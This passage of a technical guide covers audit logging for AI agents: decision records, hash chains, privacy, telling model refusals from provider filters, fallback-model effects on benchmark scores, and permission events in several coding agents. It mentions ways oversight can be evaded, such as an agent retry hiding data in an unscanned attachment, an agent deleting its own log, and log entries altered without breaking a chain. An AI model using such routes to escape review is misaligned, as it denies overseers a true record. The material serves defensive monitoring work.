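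| r, the responsible party | Responsibility attribution | Who asked for it, who ran it and who approved it? |
| σ, the protection of the record | Evidence integrity | Could somebody have changed the log since? |

The paper defines measures for the dimensions. For actions, it measures the share of relevant actions that appear in the log and, separately, the share of necessary fields that the log keeps for each one. A log that records only "shell called" for every command would score 100% on the first measure and close to zero on the second. An auditor would know how many commands the agent ran, but not whether any of them deleted the archive.

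The paper proves a short proposition about policies. Let π be a policy that a machine can check, and let F be the set of fields needed to check it. Let S be the set of steps whose records could contribute to the answer, such as a deletion and its approval. For each step s in S, let R(s) be the set of fields that an auditor can recover from the log. Then π can be decided only if every field in F appears in at least one R(s). Otherwise, the result is ⊥, meaning undecidable.

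Suppose the company's policy allows only a person to approve deletions in shared folders. To check compliance, an auditor needs the path, the decision, the type of decider and the identifier that connects them. If the log never records the type of decider, the auditor can't check whether any deletion followed the policy. Later analysis can't recover that information unless some trace of it survives elsewhere.

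The proposition follows almost directly from the definition of a required field, and the authors say it isn't a deep result. It is useful because a designer can write down the rules that an auditor will want to check and derive the log's fields from them. It covers only rules that a machine can check against fields, which excludes rules like "Don't delete anything a colleague still needs." The presence of a field also doesn't establish that its content is true.

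The paper's email example shows what lifecycle coverage adds. With linked entries, the record after the agent's query of customer records would be:

1. Proposal p1 contains the first email.
2. A decision on p1 gives the policy check as the decider, with "rejected" and the rule that matched.
3. Proposal p2 contains the rewritten email and a link showing that it is a retry of p1.
4. A decision on p2 gives the person as the decider, with "approved".
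5. An effect entry for p2 confirms that the mail server accepted the email.

An auditor can now compare the two emails. If the check blocked the first because it contained an account number and the second omits it, the agent corrected a mistake. If the second moves the number into an attachment that the check doesn't scan, the retry evaded the policy. The text that the reviewer saw also matters, because a reviewer who saw only the second email may not have known that the first was blocked. Bindschaedler and colleagues include this text in their approval field.

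Lifecycle coverage can be measured numerically. If the query, first attempt, block, second attempt, approval and sending count as six phases of one step each, a log with only the query and the sending covers two of the six phases. The paper calls the four missing steps the gap burden. To show that a phase missing from the log never occurred, the harness may have to mark the start and end of each phase.

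### The cost of checking and recording

Nian and colleagues respond to the concern that all this would slow agents down by citing a result from Yuan and colleagues' AEGIS firewall. Over 1,000 consecutive interceptions, AEGIS added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per tool call. The delay was below 14.7 milliseconds in 95% of cases and below 23.1 in 99%. A model typically takes one to thirty seconds to respond, so an extra 8.3 milliseconds would hardly be noticeable.

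Yuan and colleagues measured this time on a local deployment, so a firewall in another data centre would take longer. The time covers extracting the call, sending it to the firewall, classifying it and applying the rules, but not waiting for a person. They don't mention the time needed to sign and store the record when they describe the measurement. The checks used patterns and rules, which run much faster than a guard model that has to read the conversation. The labels on the paper's latency chart differ slightly from the text and give a median of 8.1 milliseconds.

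The two papers share authors, and Nian and colleagues list their reliance on their own tools as a limitation. They also haven't yet completed an audit of any one deployed system across all five dimensions.

Other groups' measurements support the narrower claim that writing a record takes little time and storage. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured a median of about 48 microseconds per event for their full system, and each record took 512 bytes, compared with 272 for a plain log entry. Nguyen and Husain measured about 24 microseconds for a policy check and log entry together. Both groups tested prototypes, mostly on synthetic or simulated work. Even so, storage and hashing are unlikely to be the main source of overhead, because most of the delay will come from waiting for a guard model or a person to decide.

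### Whether blocking matters more

A company with little time for safety work could reasonably put blocking first, since a deny rule would have protected the archive, while even a perfect log would only have documented its loss. Nian and colleagues accept that blocking matters a great deal, but argue that records are still needed to explain blocked actions, trace allowed ones and identify the source of a person's override. They add that a component that checks an action before it runs can also record the decision, so doing both takes little extra effort.

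The record of a blocked call should include the reason for the block, because blocks are sometimes wrong. AEGIS blocked all 48 attacks in its own test set, but it also wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls. All six were legitimate database queries containing an "or" condition that resembled an attack. A developer can make an exception for such queries only if the record identifies the pattern that matched.

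Nguyen and Husain's experiments give another reason. They ran 14 kinds of attack against agents using five models and had a panel of models judge whether each attack was stopped. With ATI's checks off, the panel judged that 43% of attacks overall were stopped. Some models refused requests that others carried out. One attack, which hid instructions in data that the agent read, never failed on two models but failed 93% of the time on another.

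An operator who counts only stopped attacks could credit a control for attacks the model itself refused, then lose that protection by switching to a cheaper model. Failed model calls can also distort the count. The paper on ATI reports that some trials without ATI's checks may have been scored on empty replies from such calls.

### Protecting the record from changes

An agent that can edit its own log can delete the evidence against it, because of an attack or an overly broad cleanup command. The file-server agent has a shell, so if the log is on the same server under an account the agent can use, the agent can delete it with `rm`. The harness should therefore send each entry directly to storage where the agent has no write permission.

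Nian and colleagues define four levels of protection against tampering. At level 0, anyone with access can change entries unnoticed. Level 1 is an append-only log, which accepts new entries but doesn't allow deletion or reordering. Level 2 adds a hash chain, and level 3 adds digital signatures.

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from content, and any change to the content almost certainly changes the hash. In a hash chain, each entry stores the hash of the one before it. If somebody changes decision 2 in the archive record from "escalated" to "approved", its hash no longer matches the one stored in decision 3.

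Bindschaedler and colleagues tested this by editing and deleting entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000. The chain alone revealed the changes at nine positions but missed those at the last entry, because no later entry held its hash. To detect those too, the researchers combined the hashes of each batch of 100 entries into a single value, called a Merkle root, and checked the entries against it.

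In a log meant to show who decided, each entry's hash should cover the whole entry, including the decider and the decision. The sample code in the AEGIS paper computes the hash from the trace identifier, agent, tool call, time and previous hash, but not the decision. If the real software works like the sample, and the tool-call field doesn't itself contain the decision, somebody could change "block" to "allow" without breaking the hash chain.

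A digital signature lets others verify that the holder of a secret key signed an entry. An agent that can read the key can sign false entries, so the key should be stored where the agent can't read it. Signing an old entry doesn't show that it was unaltered before the signing. An entry with a valid signature can also be wrong, for example if the harness records a timeout as a human rejection.

Even with signatures, an operator could keep two consistent versions of a log and show a different one to each auditor. Bindschaedler and colleagues could detect this only by publishing a fingerprint of each batch outside the operator's control. They used a blockchain, at an estimated cost of $2.30 per 100,000 events, and consider this worthwhile for disputes between organisations that share no trusted intermediary. For an internal audit, they recommend hash chains with write-once storage, which would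 suit the file-server company.

### Entries that nobody wrote

A hash chain can show that the existing entries are unchanged, but not that the log is complete. Help Net Security's *Halo-record*, a report of 31 August 2026 on a logging package by the developer Brian Kuan, describes how an operator could delete a day of embarrassing entries and recompute the chain, and the file would still pass every check. Kuan's remedy is to have an outside witness regularly store the number of entries and the latest hash. The operator then can't delete any of those entries without creating a mismatch with the stored values.

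The witness can't help if an action never reached the recorder. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals for this reason, and AEGIS doesn't cover calls made outside the software it monitors. Such gaps also occur in real investigations. Kuan told Help Net Security that the agent behind the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, took roughly 17,600 actions over five days, and that the company could recover only some of the agent's logs.

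One precaution is to block actions that the recorder can't observe. Some tools run on a remote server that the model provider calls while the model is still generating its response, so Inspect can't approve those calls. When an approval policy is active, Inspect raises an error instead of letting them run without review.

Another way to check for missing entries is to compare the log with an independent count. *Mandato* (2026), a proposal for enforcing signed permissions on agents, describes a planned test that would count the calls that reach the tools and check what share has a matching log entry. The test would restart the enforcement software and interrupt the service that makes decisions, since entries are most likely to go missing then. The target is 100%, and any gap counts as a defect. The paper has no results from this test yet.

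The file-server company could do something similar with the operating system's record of deletions. If that record contains a deletion by the agent's account with no matching proposal, the command bypassed the recorder.

### Detail and privacy

Exact arguments make the record useful, but they can contain passwords, customer data or the text of private emails. A log that collects them from every agent in a company becomes a valuable target for attackers. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that detailed audit records conflict with laws that require organisations to collect as little personal data as possible, but leave open how to resolve this.

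A record can store only a hash of the arguments, as ATI does. An investigator who already has the command can then confirm that it matches the record. But the hash alone doesn't show which folder the agent tried to delete, so an investigator can't use it to check a rule about shared folders. The harness can avoid this problem by recording the facts that a rule needs, such as "path type: shared", before it hashes the rest. Ordinary hashes also protect predictable content poorly, because an attacker can hash likely commands and compare the results with the record. Including a secret key in the calculation prevents this as long as the key stays secret.

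Redaction removes the sensitive parts and keeps the rest. Kuan's package stores hashed values with a redacted summary, and finds secrets by matching common formats. Format matching will catch a standard card number, but it may miss a folder named after an employee's disciplinary case.

Bindschaedler and colleagues keep the full content but encrypt it separately from the record. The chain contains only a hash and basic details such as the tool's name and the time. Each event has its own key, which the system derives from a batch key and the event's identifier. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand receives three keys, which can't open the others. Anyone who obtains the batch key, for example through a court order, can open every event in that batch.

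The same design complicates deletion. Destroying one event's key achieves nothing if the system can derive it again, so the operator has to destroy or replace the batch key. The authors don't claim that this satisfies European data protection law.

Whether to record the model's written reasoning is harder to decide. Bindschaedler and colleagues exclude it from their records because it varies between models, may contain private information and may be subject to a provider's contract terms. Reasoning can help a developer understand why the model proposed the deletion, but nobody needs it to establish who stopped the command. The company can leave it out of the decision record and keep it with the transcript, under tighter access and for a shorter period.

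## Telling a model's refusal from a provider's filter

The records described so far start from a tool call. If the file-server agent never issues one for the archive, the model may have declined, or a filter at the provider may have cut off its response. The harness has to determine which happened from the response it received. A provider's API, through which the harness calls the model, returns a field that gives the reason a response ended. That field usually shows when a filter cut off the response, but a model's own refusal often looks like any other reply.

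### How a model declines

| Form | Example from the file server | What the log contains |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal in prose | "I won't delete this folder, because other departments use it." | Text, an ordinary ending and no tool call |
| Question | "Does anyone still need the archive?" | Text, an ordinary ending and no tool call |
| Safer action | The agent compresses old log files instead | A tool call for a different action |
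| Silence | An empty reply | An ordinary ending and no content |

In Anthropic's API, the field is `stop_reason`. The value `end_turn` means that the model finished its response naturally, according to Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* as of 30 November 2026. A refusal in prose, a question and a report of success can all have this value. If the model calls a tool to take a safer action instead, the value is `tool_use`, as it would have been for the deletion.

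A safer action is hard to interpret if no text comes with it. An agent that compresses log files may have rejected the idea of deleting the archive, or the idea may never have come up. The harness should record a refusal only if the model mentions the action it is leaving out.

An agent's silence is also weak evidence that the model refused. Anthropic describes empty replies of two or three tokens that end with `end_turn`, typically after a tool result. One cause is a harness that adds text after every tool result. The model picks up the pattern and ends its turn so that the text can follow. An agent that stops responding after listing the folders may have a badly built harness. A response can also reach its length limit in the middle of a tool call, which Anthropic's API reports as `max_tokens`. If the harness drops the incomplete call without saving that value, the log will look as if the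 model chose not to act.

### The fields that mark a filter

A provider filter is usually a classifier, a separate model that judges whether a request or response falls into a forbidden category. Each API marks its intervention differently:

| API | Value that marks a filter | Sign of the model's own choice |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Messages | `refusal` | Ordinary text |
| OpenAI Chat Completions | `content_filter` | A message part called `refusal`, or ordinary text |
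| Amazon Bedrock | `guardrail_intervened` or `content_filtered` | Ordinary text |

In its undated API reference, OpenAI defines `content_filter` to mean that its filters flagged some content, which the response omits. It describes the `refusal` part as "The refusal message generated by the model". So "refusal" refers to the model's action in OpenAI's API but to a filter's in Anthropic's, as the next part explains. A company that merges logs from both should store the API's name next to the original value.

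Amazon Bedrock, a service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), hosts models from several companies and lets customers set up guardrails, which are filters with rules the customer chooses. According to AWS's undated guide *Include a guardrail with the Converse API*, a response has the value `guardrail_intervened` if a guardrail detected blocked content, and a trace of the guardrail's assessment is available if the customer turned tracing on. AWS's *MessageStopEvent*, also undated, lists `content_filtered` as a separate value, along with `malformed_tool_use`, which suggests a technical failure. A sample response from AWS shows that Claude models on Bedrock can also return Anthropic's `refusal`, so a Bedrock log may contain interventions by two companies' filters.

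Software between the API and the log can obscure these differences. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, keeps separate values for filtered content, guardrails and Anthropic-style refusals. But Inspect renames Anthropic's `refusal` to `content_filter`, according to UK AISI's *Fallbacks* (as of 24 November 2026). A search of an Inspect log for the stop reason "refusal" will therefore miss these cases, though the new name is arguably clearer.

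A developer who uses another provider, such as Google, should look up the definition of each value before assigning it to a decider.

### What Anthropic's "refusal" reports

Anthropic has described this value in ways that suggest the model made the choice. A 2025 copy of its documentation described it as Claude refusing "due to safety concerns". As of 12 March 2026, its Agent SDK guide defined it as "The model declined to fulfill the request."

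The clearest current account is in Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, as of 23 November 2026, which separates three cases:

- A classifier that intervenes produces `stop_reason: "refusal"`.
- Input that fails a validation or copyright check produces an error with the code 400.
- A refusal by the model itself arrives as a standard text response.

Anthropic's reference pages and Strands Agents both define `refusal` as a classifier's intervention. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, an Anthropic tutorial of 9 June, state instead that the model's own refusals also appear as `refusal`. The reference pages are newer and cover all of Anthropic's models, so a log should label the value "provider filter".

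It is not certain that a refusal without a category came from the provider's filter. The details sent with a refusal normally include a category that names the policy area, and Bricken and colleagues use that name to identify which classifier acted. On their account, an empty category could mean that the model declined. Anthropic's documentation, as of 24 November 2026, describes an empty category as a normal, permanent value for refusals that fit no named area. "Provider filter" is still the better label, but the log should keep the empty value so that someone can recount these cases if Anthropic revises its description.

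Anthropic lists five categories: `cyber`, `bio`, `frontier_llm` (help with building competing models), `general_harms`, and `reasoning_extraction`. The last covers prompts that ask the model to reproduce its internal reasoning in its output, including in a "reasoning" field of a tool's input. A developer who adds such a field to log why the agent acts may cause the filter to stop the agent. Anthropic suggests asking for a short explanation or a summary of actions instead.

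If the classifier intervenes before the model has written anything, the empty response doesn't show whether the model would have complied or declined. Anthropic advises developers to discard partial output, which is right for running the agent. But a half-written `rm` command is worth keeping in the log, marked as incomplete, because it is evidence of what the model was starting to propose.

Ten refusals in a row may come from a single passage, such as a listing of malware samples in the archive. Anthropic warns that the classifier will keep declining if the harness continues the conversation without removing or rephrasing the turn that triggered it.

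As of 8 November 2026, a refused turn in Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service for running agents, can have the stop reason `end_turn`. A log that stored only the stop reason would then show a normal ending. Anthropic therefore tells developers to treat a turn as refused if either the stop reason or the accompanying details have the type "refusal".

### Claude Code's refusal event

Claude Code can send records of its activity to a company's own monitoring system. According to Anthropic's guide of 10 October 2026, it logs an `api_refusal` event when an API request returns `stop_reason: "refusal"`. Because the response is technically successful, Claude Code does not also log an `api_error` event, so a dashboard that counts only errors won't show the refusal.

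The event gives the requested model, the request's identifier, the number of the attempt and the part of Claude Code that made the request. Three further fields need careful reading:

- `server_fallback_hop` is true if the API has already retried the request on a different model, so that the user never saw this refusal. It is false if the request ended in a refusal. One turn can produce both kinds of event, when the second model's response is also refused.
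- `has_category` is true for four of the five categories. It is false if the category is empty or outside those four, so a `general_harms` refusal looks the same as one with no category. The field is absent if the API retried on another model.
- `category` holds the name itself, but only if the company has turned on the logging of tool details and `has_category` is true.

An ordinary refusal in prose doesn't trigger this event, because its stop reason isn't "refusal". If the file-server agent writes that it won't delete a shared folder, Claude Code writes an `assistant_response` event, as it does for any reply with text. By default, that event gives the length of the text but replaces the words with a redaction marker, so a reader of the log can't tell the refusal from a note that the job is done. To find such refusals, the company has to set `OTEL_LOG_ASSISTANT_RESPONSES=1` before the session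 or keep the transcript.

Even with text logging on, a silent reply leaves no `assistant_response` event, since Claude Code writes one only when the response contains text.

### When another model answers

A hook can change an action by narrowing a command, whereas fallback changes which model proposes the action. In a fallback, the provider passes a declined request to another model, and the API returns a single response. A developer can name up to three fallback models or let Anthropic choose one based on the refusal's category. Rate limits and server errors on the first model don't trigger a fallback.

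Suppose the archive contains malware samples, and the classifier stops Claude Opus 5.5 as it starts to respond. Claude Opus 4.8 takes over and proposes the deletion. An investigator who looked only at the requested model would blame Opus 5.5 for a command it never wrote. The entry for the filter's decision could be:

```
DECISION
request_id:       req-7731
proposal_id:      none, stopped before a tool call
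decider_type:     provider filter
decider_id:       Anthropic safety classifier
decision:         rejected
raw_value:        fallback block, trigger "refusal"
category:         cyber
requested_model:  claude-opus-5-5
serving_model:    claude-opus-4-8
```

The deletion then gets its own proposal entry, with Opus 4.8 as the model.

Anthropic's API response records a switch to a fallback model in three places. The `model` field names the model that produced the returned message, a content block marks where the second model took over, and the `usage.iterations` list has an entry for each attempt. The list is the most dependable. For about an hour after a fallback, the API may send later turns of the same conversation straight to the second model. Those turns have no such block because no classifier declined them, but the list still includes an entry of type `fallback_message`. That entry shows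 only that a fallback model ran, so the harness must also check that the response didn't end in another refusal.

If a classifier intervenes partway through a streamed response, which the API sends piece by piece, the second model continues from the text already written, so one reply can contain text from both models. If the response isn't streamed, the API discards the first model's partial text and the second model starts over.

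These formats are still changing. In June, Bricken and colleagues wrote that a streamed response gave no sign of a fallback that happened before any output. By late November, Anthropic's documentation showed such a response starting with a block that included the refusal's category. But UK AISI's page from the same day says the API doesn't report the category after a successful fallback. A developer who needs the category should test a real response before relying on either account.

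### Scores "with fallback"

The question of who answered also affects benchmarks. Let r be the share of questions that a filter declines. Let a be the requested model's accuracy on the questions it answers, and b the fallback model's accuracy on the rest. An evaluator can then report three different scores:

- With fallback, the score is (1 − r)a + rb.
- With refusals counted as failures, it is (1 − r)a.
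- On the requested model's own answers alone, it is a.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an undated article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, compares evaluators' choices in testing Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model. It reports that the testing company Vals AI published one set of scores with fallback to Opus 4.8 and another that counted refusals as failures. The two scores on its overall index were close, at 75.14% and 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score was 93.18% with fallback and 55.56% without.

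The gap of 37.62 points equals rb, the share of questions that the filter declined and Opus 4.8 then answered correctly. If both scores come from the same run, the filter declined between 38% and 44% of the questions, because neither model can exceed 100% accuracy. The 93% therefore measures two models and a filter working together, and the 55.56% is a poor measure of Fable 5's knowledge of science.

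Scoring only the model's own answers introduces a different bias, because the filter selects questions by subject. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone and 17.6% of those where Opus 4.8 had taken over. Some of that difference may come from the tasks rather than the models. Evaluators who ran Fable 5 through Claude Code had to search its logs to separate the two groups, because the answers didn't show the switch.

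A label such as "Max Effort, Default Fallback", used in Artificial Analysis' undated comparison *Claude Fable 5.1 vs Claude Opus 5*, means that the score is for the model and its fallback combined. The label doesn't show how much of the work the fallback model did. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, reported on 1 September that fallback models had produced about 4% of Fable 5.1's output tokens across its index. This suggests that other models had little effect on the overall score, although their share of tokens may differ from their share of questions. Their share on a single science benchmark could be far higher.

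The date also matters, because a provider can change the filter and keep the model's name. *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed*, an undated report by the model evaluation company Mercor, gives a score of 54.8% on a software engineering benchmark after Anthropic re-released Fable 5. That was about 10 points below its June score. Mercor's main explanation is a new classifier that sent more harmless coding requests to Opus 4.8, which scored 45.3% on its own.

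Without fallback, the score alone may not reveal a refusal, because a refused test case in Inspect typically scores zero, the same as a genuine failure, according to UK AISI. Inspect's `fail_on_refusal` option instead raises an error that includes the model and the refusal category.

### A guardrail missing from the audit log

Redpanda's Agentic Data Plane, a preview product, passes calls from agents and other applications to model providers and can apply guardrails. With most providers, Redpanda's own gateway runs the guardrail. When it does, a blocked call appears in the audit log as "Denied" with the guardrail's name, according to Redpanda's *Review Blocked Requests* as of 25 November 2026.

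When Bedrock is the provider, it enforces the guardrail inside the model call, and Redpanda's audit log doesn't attribute the block to the guardrail. If the file-server company moved its agent to a model on Bedrock, the audit log would no longer show blocks by that guardrail, even if the guardrail stopped as many calls as before. Redpanda directs users to its transcript, a view of the request's trace that includes messages and guardrail activity. An auditor with only the audit log would miss the cause of the block.

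The product can also make a filter's block look like a model's refusal. When a guardrail blocks a call without an agent identity, the caller receives a message that the operator wrote in advance, formatted as a normal model reply. If the message is "Sorry, I can't help with that", anyone reading the conversation will probably think the model refused. Calls with an agent identity get an error with the code `guardrail_intervened` instead, unless the guardrail acts partway through a streamed response. In that case, the agent also receives the message as ordinary text.

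If the gateway can't complete its guardrail check, it rejects the call with error code 502 and the message "guardrail evaluation failed". The log should record this as a technical failure.

### From signals to a label

The harness should save the original response before any other software renames its fields. It can then go through these checks in order and stop at the first that settles the matter:

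1. **The call returned an error.** If the error names a guardrail that the provider ran, the label is "provider filter". If the operator's own gateway ran the guardrail, the decider is code. A timeout or rate limit is a technical failure. An error 400 from Anthropic may come from a badly formed request or a copyright check, so the label is "unknown" if the error message doesn't settle it.
2. **The ending field has a filter's value.** The label is "provider filter".
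3. **A fallback model answered.** The harness records "provider filter" for the model that the classifier stopped, then applies the remaining checks to the other model's response. If the API went straight to the fallback model, the entry should link to the earlier refusal, because no filter acted on this turn.
4. **The response hit a length limit or contains a malformed tool call.** This is a technical failure.
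5. **The text matches a message that the operator wrote for blocked calls.** A guardrail stopped the call, and the label depends on who ran it, as with an error.
6. **The text declines the action, or asks before taking it.** The label is "model".
7. **The reply is empty, or nobody kept the text.** The label is "unknown".

If a reply is empty and correcting the message structure doesn't help, Anthropic suggests sending a new message such as "Please continue". If the model then explains that it won't delete the archive, that answer counts as a refusal, but it doesn't prove that the earlier empty reply was one.

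### Finding refusals in prose

Code can check most of these signals, but a person or a model has to read the text to recognise a refusal. Searching for phrases like "I can't" misses refusals that take the form of a question or a safer action. It also wrongly flags replies from models that were unable to act because they lacked the necessary tool.

A company can start with a random sample of responses that ended normally, including those with tool calls. Two people label each response independently, using a written definition of refusal. They need to see the reply, the earlier messages and the list of available tools, and they should be able to answer "unclear". If they find no refusals in 300 responses, the true rate is probably below 1%, at 95% confidence.

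For larger logs, a judging model can apply the same definition. The company first runs it on the responses that people have labelled to measure s, the share of real refusals it flags, and e, the share of other responses it wrongly flags. If the judge flags a share f of the whole log, the estimated true share of refusals is (f − e) / (s − e).

Suppose the judge flags 400 of 10,000 responses, catches 90% of real refusals and wrongly flags 2% of everything else. The estimated refusal rate is (0.04 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02), or about 2.3%, roughly 227 refusals. Nearly half of the flagged responses would be false alarms, so a person should read any that matter to an investigation. The error rates also need to be measured again whenever the agent or judge changes, because a new model may word its refusals differently.

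A provider's filter can also block the judge, for example when the transcript is about malware. Inspect's `fail_on_refusal` setting can apply to judging models as well as to the agent. If a filter blocks the judge, the company should label the response it was judging "unknown" or have a person label it, because counting it as "no refusal" would bias the estimate in the subjects where refusals are most common.

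## Recording what harness code blocked or changed

If the model requests the deletion and no filter stops its response, the call reaches the harness, where code can block it, change it or let it run. Claude Code writes a `tool_decision` event for each permission decision. According to Anthropic's monitoring guide, as of 10 October 2026, the event for an automatic block of the archive's deletion would include:

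```
tool_name:    Bash
tool_use_id:  toolu_0412
decision:     reject
source:       config
```

The command appears only if the company has turned on detail logging with `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS=1`. Otherwise a reader learns only that the agent tried a shell command and Claude Code blocked it.

### What "config" hides

The value `config` means that Claude Code decided automatically, without asking anyone. The guide lists seven possible grounds and says that the event doesn't indicate which one matched:

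| What matched | Who is behind it | How to correct a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Project settings | Whoever maintains the project's files | Edit the project's settings |
| A rule in personal settings | The user | Edit the user's own settings |
| Company policy | An administrator | Ask the administrator |
| A command-line flag | Whoever wrote the start command | Change the start command |
| The active permission mode | Whoever chose the mode, or Anthropic's default | Switch modes |
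| An earlier grant in the same session | The user, some time before | Start a new session |
| A tool that counts as inherently safe | Anthropic | Add a rule or hook for the tool |

The last two grounds can explain only an acceptance, which leaves five for the blocked deletion. A developer who guesses the wrong one may spend an afternoon editing project settings when an administrator's policy blocked the command. The ambiguity is more worrying for an acceptance, because a standing approval that a user gave weeks ago also appears as `config` when Claude Code applies it again in an interactive session.

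A `config` decision doesn't always come from a rule. Claude Code also reports `config` when its request for permission fails, for instance because the developer's callback returned an invalid result. Before version 2.1.216, it reported these failures as `user_reject`, so they look like a person's refusal in older logs.

The opposite error, recording a decision made by code as a person's, also occurs. In non-interactive sessions and those run through the Agent SDK, a call that matches a deny rule in the user's personal settings appears as `user_reject`, although nobody saw a prompt. Anthropic's separate counter for file edits treats every entry as a "user decision", yet the possible sources include `config` and `hook`. A chart built on that counter would overstate how often people reviewed edits.

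The guide lists no source value for a guard model. Auto mode is a permission mode, so its denials presumably appear as `config` too. If so, a denial based on a guard model's judgement about this deletion looks the same as a denial from a fixed rule written earlier.

One extra field, containing a reference to the exact rule that settled the call, would remove most of this ambiguity. It needs the rule's text, the place where it was defined and the version of that file. Claude Code already has suitable names for the places. When it lists the active hooks at the start of a session, it labels them `userSettings`, `projectSettings`, `localSettings`, `flagSettings`, `policySettings` or `pluginHook`. With the same names for rules, the event could read:

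```
source:        config
matched_rule:  policySettings, version 31, deny Bash(rm *)
also_matched:  userSettings, version 4, deny Bash(rm -rf *)
```

Decisions made without a rule would need their own values, such as `permission_mode`, `session_grant`, `safe_tool` and `prompt_failed`. The `also_matched` line is optional, but without it an administrator might remove the company rule and find that the agent still can't run the command because the user's own rule also blocks it.

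A company can get part of this without waiting for Anthropic. Hooks run before Claude Code applies its rules, so a hook can enforce the most important prohibitions itself and log the rule it applied. Claude Code passes each call's `tool_use_id` to the hook and includes it in the `tool_decision` event, so a program can match the hook's log entry to the event.

Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, as of 22 November 2026, describes a `PermissionDenied` event that fires when auto mode denies a call. A hook on that event can write the missing entry for guard-model denials, though the event also fires when the guard model produced no verdict. In other cases, an investigator has to work out from the saved settings which rules match the command, which gives a single answer only if one rule matches.

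### The same event in Codex and Gemini CLI

Codex writes a `codex.tool_decision` event that shows whether a tool call was approved or denied and whether the decision came from the configuration or the user, according to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* as of 3 June 2026. OpenAI's more detailed, undated guide in the Codex code repository lists four decisions: `approved`, `approved_for_session`, `denied` and `abort`. According to that guide, the event has a `call_id` that also appears on `codex.tool_result`, so a reader can match a decision to its outcome.

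The software may record more than these guides describe. *Log automated reviewer approval sources distinctly* (gabec-openai, 2026), a code change of 19 March, gives approvals by Codex's guard model their own source, `automated_reviewer`. Approvals directly from a user keep the value `user`. Claude Code's guide does not make this distinction. The summary of the change mentions only approvals, so a developer can trigger a denial to check how Codex labels it.

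Codex can export logs and also traces, which are timed records of each step. OpenAI removed `tool_decision` events and raw tool arguments from the traces so that companies could safely collect traces from employees. A company that collects only traces will therefore have a record of when the deletion happened but not of who allowed it.

Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, records the decision and the outcome in a single event. In a 2025 copy of its documentation, Google describes a `gemini_cli.tool_call` event that contains the function's name and arguments, whether the call succeeded, and an optional decision. Kipruto (2025) added the decision in *telemetry*, a code change of 12 June, because recording success alone was inadequate: a user can reject a call that would have worked or accept one that fails.

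| Tool | Decision values | Values for who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | `accept`, `reject` | `config`, `hook` and four values for users |
| Codex | `approved`, `approved_for_session`, `denied`, `abort` | `config`, `user` and, for approvals, `automated_reviewer` |
| Gemini CLI (2025) | `accept`, `reject`, `modify` | None of the decision values identifies the decider |

Of the three tools, only Gemini CLI has a value for a changed call. But Kipruto designed the field for users' decisions, and `reject` on its own can't show whether a person or a rule rejected the call. Google may have changed the event since 2025, so it's worth testing the current version before relying on it. All three tools export these events only after somebody turns on telemetry.

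None of the documented events contains the rule that matched. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) shows rules that consist of a command pattern, a decision and a written justification, such as "Allows Kubernetes resource inspection for debugging." If the decision record included the justification, a reader could see why the rule exists as well as what it matched.

According to Google's undated guide *Policy engine*, a rule in Gemini CLI can have a tool name, a command prefix, a decision and a priority, and the program combines all the rule files in a folder. A record should therefore include the name of the rule's file and the rule's priority. Otherwise a reader who finds a rule that forbids `rm` can't tell whether a rule in another file outranked it.

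### Which hook, and what kind

In Claude Code's `tool_decision` event, the source `hook` means some hook returned the decision. A second event, `hook_execution_complete`, reports how many hooks ran and how many blocked. For the archive, it might show that three hooks matched `PreToolUse:Bash` and one blocked. The event doesn't list each hook's result, and its documented fields don't include the call's `tool_use_id`. If the agent issued two shell commands almost simultaneously, the event alone wouldn't show which one the hook blocked.

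In Claude Code, a hook can be a shell command, a web service, an external tool, a prompt to a language model or a second agent. A hook that sends the agent's command to a language model works as a guard model, and a web service could pass the decision to a person. The decider type in the record should therefore describe what made the judgement, and the hook should be recorded as the route by which the answer arrived.

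Each hook should therefore write its own entry, with:

- the call's identifier
- the hook's kind, file and version
- the input it received
- the answer it returned, including "no decision"
- its exit code or error, if it failed

The entry should also record where the hook was defined. Anthropic's reference lists seven places where someone can define a hook, and hooks from different settings files add to each other rather than replacing each other. A hook inside a skill, a package of instructions that the agent can load, applies only after the agent has invoked that skill. So a command could run before the agent invokes the skill and fail afterwards, with no change to any settings file.

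A hook can also act before the model has proposed anything. Google's *Hooks reference*, an undated guide to Gemini CLI, describes a hook that runs before each request to the model. It can switch the request to a different model or supply a finished response, in which case Gemini CLI never calls the model. If that response reads "I can't delete shared folders", the transcript appears to show the model refusing, even though it was never called. Google also describes a hook that can reject the agent's final answer and force a retry, and one that can block a user's message and remove it from the history. Each of these interventions needs its own entry, because there is no tool call to attach it to.

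### Five kinds of answer in Strands Agents

Strands Agents originally had only general hooks, which stop a call by setting a cancel field on it. The framework then can't tell whether the hook meant a firm denial or a suggestion to try again, and if two hooks set the field, the last one wins. Strands Agents' *Interventions*, as of 22 September 2026, describes a layer built on top of those hooks in which each handler returns one of five typed answers. A log can translate them as follows:

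| Answer | What happens to the tool call | Entry in the decision record |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | It continues unchanged | Approved by this handler |
| Deny | The framework blocks it and skips the remaining handlers | Rejected |
| Guide | The framework cancels it and sends the model feedback | Rejected, with the feedback and a link to any retry |
| Confirm | The agent pauses until a person answers | Escalated |
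| Transform | The handler changes the content and the call goes on | Altered, with the arguments before and after |

The types make the log clearer, but some are still ambiguous. Proceed is the default for every check that a handler doesn't define, so it may mean that the handler approved the deletion or never examined it. Confirm doesn't always involve a person, because a developer can supply the answer "yes" in advance, and the agent then continues without pausing. In that case, the record should name code as the decider.

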